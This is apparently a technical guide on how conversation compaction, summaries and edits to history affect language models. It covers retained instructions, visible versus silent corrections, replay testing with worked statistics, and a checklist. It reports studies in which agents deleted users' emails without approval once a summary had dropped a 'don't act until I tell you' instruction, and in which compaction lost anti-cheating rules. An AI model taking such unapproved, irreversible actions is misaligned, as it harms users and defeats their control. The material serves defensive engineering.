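A summary is a new text, and the model has nothing to check it against. If the conversation about 17 × 24 is summarized as "The product is 418, and the user wants to add 10", the model receives this as the record of the conversation, even though the product is 408. In one of Anthropic's client tools, the summary replaces the entire history and carries the assistant label. This makes it a synthetic assistant turn, even if the same model wrote it.

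Omitting an instruction from a summary can do as much damage as adding an error. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when the user sent a message such as "continue". In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had never authorised. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions.

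In wider tests, the summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping just the five most recent turns lost all of them, because the researchers had put the instructions in the first message. Extracting the user's standing instructions separately and adding them after the summary worked best, preserving more than 90%.

An agent can lose its rules when its conversation is compacted and still do its task well. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. However, on one programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped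 instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Developers should therefore keep standing rules in the system prompt or in a list the client adds after every compaction. They should also be careful about using a cheaper model to write the summaries. Salle and colleagues found that methods that discard more, including this one, lowered some models' scores on the paper-reproduction test by up to 20 points but did not lower the scores of others. An Anthropic guide shows developers how to test what survives a summary. For example, a developer can plant a rule early in a test conversation, force a compaction, and then ask for something the rule forbids.

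### Starting again

When a user has given a task in pieces and the model has guessed wrongly, Laban and Hayashi's results support starting a new conversation with the complete instructions in one message. That message should include the user's decisions and the approaches that failed. If a model drafts it, the user should read it before sending it.

Clearing the conversation history doesn't always help. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) includes a test of AI agents that had received misleading information and then a correction. Agents that kept the earlier dialogue made 62 of 120 decisions correctly, and agents with a cleared history made 57. The difference is too small to show that clearing did harm, but the researchers had predicted a benefit and found none. The old dialogue may also have contained useful information about the task.

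### Correcting a wrong turn

Suppose the history contains an assistant turn that gives 17 × 24 as 418, and the developer knows the product is 408. The client can silently change the turn to 408, or leave it unchanged and add a message: "The earlier answer of 418 was wrong. 17 × 24 is 408."

A silent edit is usually clearer for the model, because the error is gone. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer and then withdraw the claim. The study tested seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. Withdrawing the claim, or telling the model to ignore it, restored the model's normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 of the 14. A neutral summary did so in 11, and removing the misleading turns did so in all 14. The last result is almost guaranteed, because removal leaves nearly the same text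 as the comparison conversation.

Shnaidman also kept the misleading history and added trusted evidence for the right answer. Accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. The evidence came from the test's answer key, so this is a best case, but it suggests that a visible correction should give the right answer and its source rather than only say that the earlier answer was wrong.

Stronger models may cope better with errors that stay in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution before a problem. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 52% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B but only from 89% to 88% for GPT-5. In another test, telling models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Proposals and requirements that a user has dropped can cause similar errors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*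 (2026) examined new errors that ten models made after a user had considered changing a task. When the user had rejected the change, 60% of these wrong answers included it, and when the user had accepted it, 31% still contained the old requirement.

A silent edit is worse for the user. The screen still shows 418, and the user may already have copied it into a spreadsheet. If the user asks why the model said 418, the model will find only 408 in its history and may deny the mistake. The edit can also make later turns inconsistent with the corrected one. If the model had answered 428 to "add 10", the history now goes from 408 to 428, and the client has to correct that turn too.

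A visible correction is also cheaper because it adds only a few tokens at the end and leaves the cache and the signed reasoning intact. With a silent edit, the client can lose both, and Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens.

A visible correction with the right answer is the better first step. If the model keeps returning to the error, the developer can edit the working copy, keep the original in the log, and tell the user on screen what changed. The client should, however, remove passwords and malicious instructions at once, and Anthropic's rule about later reasoning blocks applies to both.

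### A replay test

A developer who suspects that an old turn is causing bad answers can test it directly:

1. Log the exact request that led to the bad answer, including the system prompt, tools, settings, model version and any edits that the provider reported.
2. Send it again unedited, at least 20 times, to find out how often the fault occurs by chance.
3. Change one turn and send the new version the same number of times.
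4. Compare the success rates, using a definition of success chosen before the first run.

The developer should alternate runs of the two versions, in case the provider's service changes during the test. Tools should return recorded results, so that a replay can't take real actions such as deleting emails. If the edit would invalidate later reasoning blocks, the developer should remove those blocks from both versions, so that the edit remains the only difference between them. The developer should also check for later answers that repeat the error, because they can hide the effect of fixing the first one. A third version with a harmless change of similar length would show whether any edit makes a difference.

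Take the t-SNE request as an invented example. The developer counts a reply as a success if the code runs and draws the right plot. With the original history, 12 of 20 replies succeed. With the UMAP answer cut to one sentence, 18 of 20 do. The difference is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.30 ± 0.25,

or roughly 5 to 55 points. The old answer probably does harm, but the harm could be small or very large. With the same rates and only 10 runs each (6 and 9 successes), the interval would run from about −6 to 66 points and would not exclude zero. With 40 runs each, it would narrow to about 12 to 48.

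The approximation slightly overstates the evidence for a difference when samples are this small. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on it, gives a 6.5% chance of a split at least this uneven if the edit made no difference. A developer should do more than 20 runs before rewriting a product based on the results. Testing many turns also makes false alarms more likely, and ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

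Even a clear result applies only to this request. To find out whether summaries help in general, the developer has to repeat the comparison on many conversations, including some where the user refers back to an old answer.

### A checklist

A system that handles history well should pass these checks:

- The developer can retrieve the exact request behind any reply and find out what the provider cleared or summarised.
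- The application keeps every original response, separately from the working copy.
- A rule planted at the start of a conversation still holds after several compactions.
- The model can answer a question about the exact wording of an old answer, or it admits that it no longer has the text.
- Users can tell when the application has shortened or corrected the conversation.
- Users can start again with a restated task and check the restatement first.
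- Actions that need approval stay blocked even when a summary has lost the instruction.
- The team replays a fixed set of conversations before it changes the model, the summary prompt or the compaction threshold.
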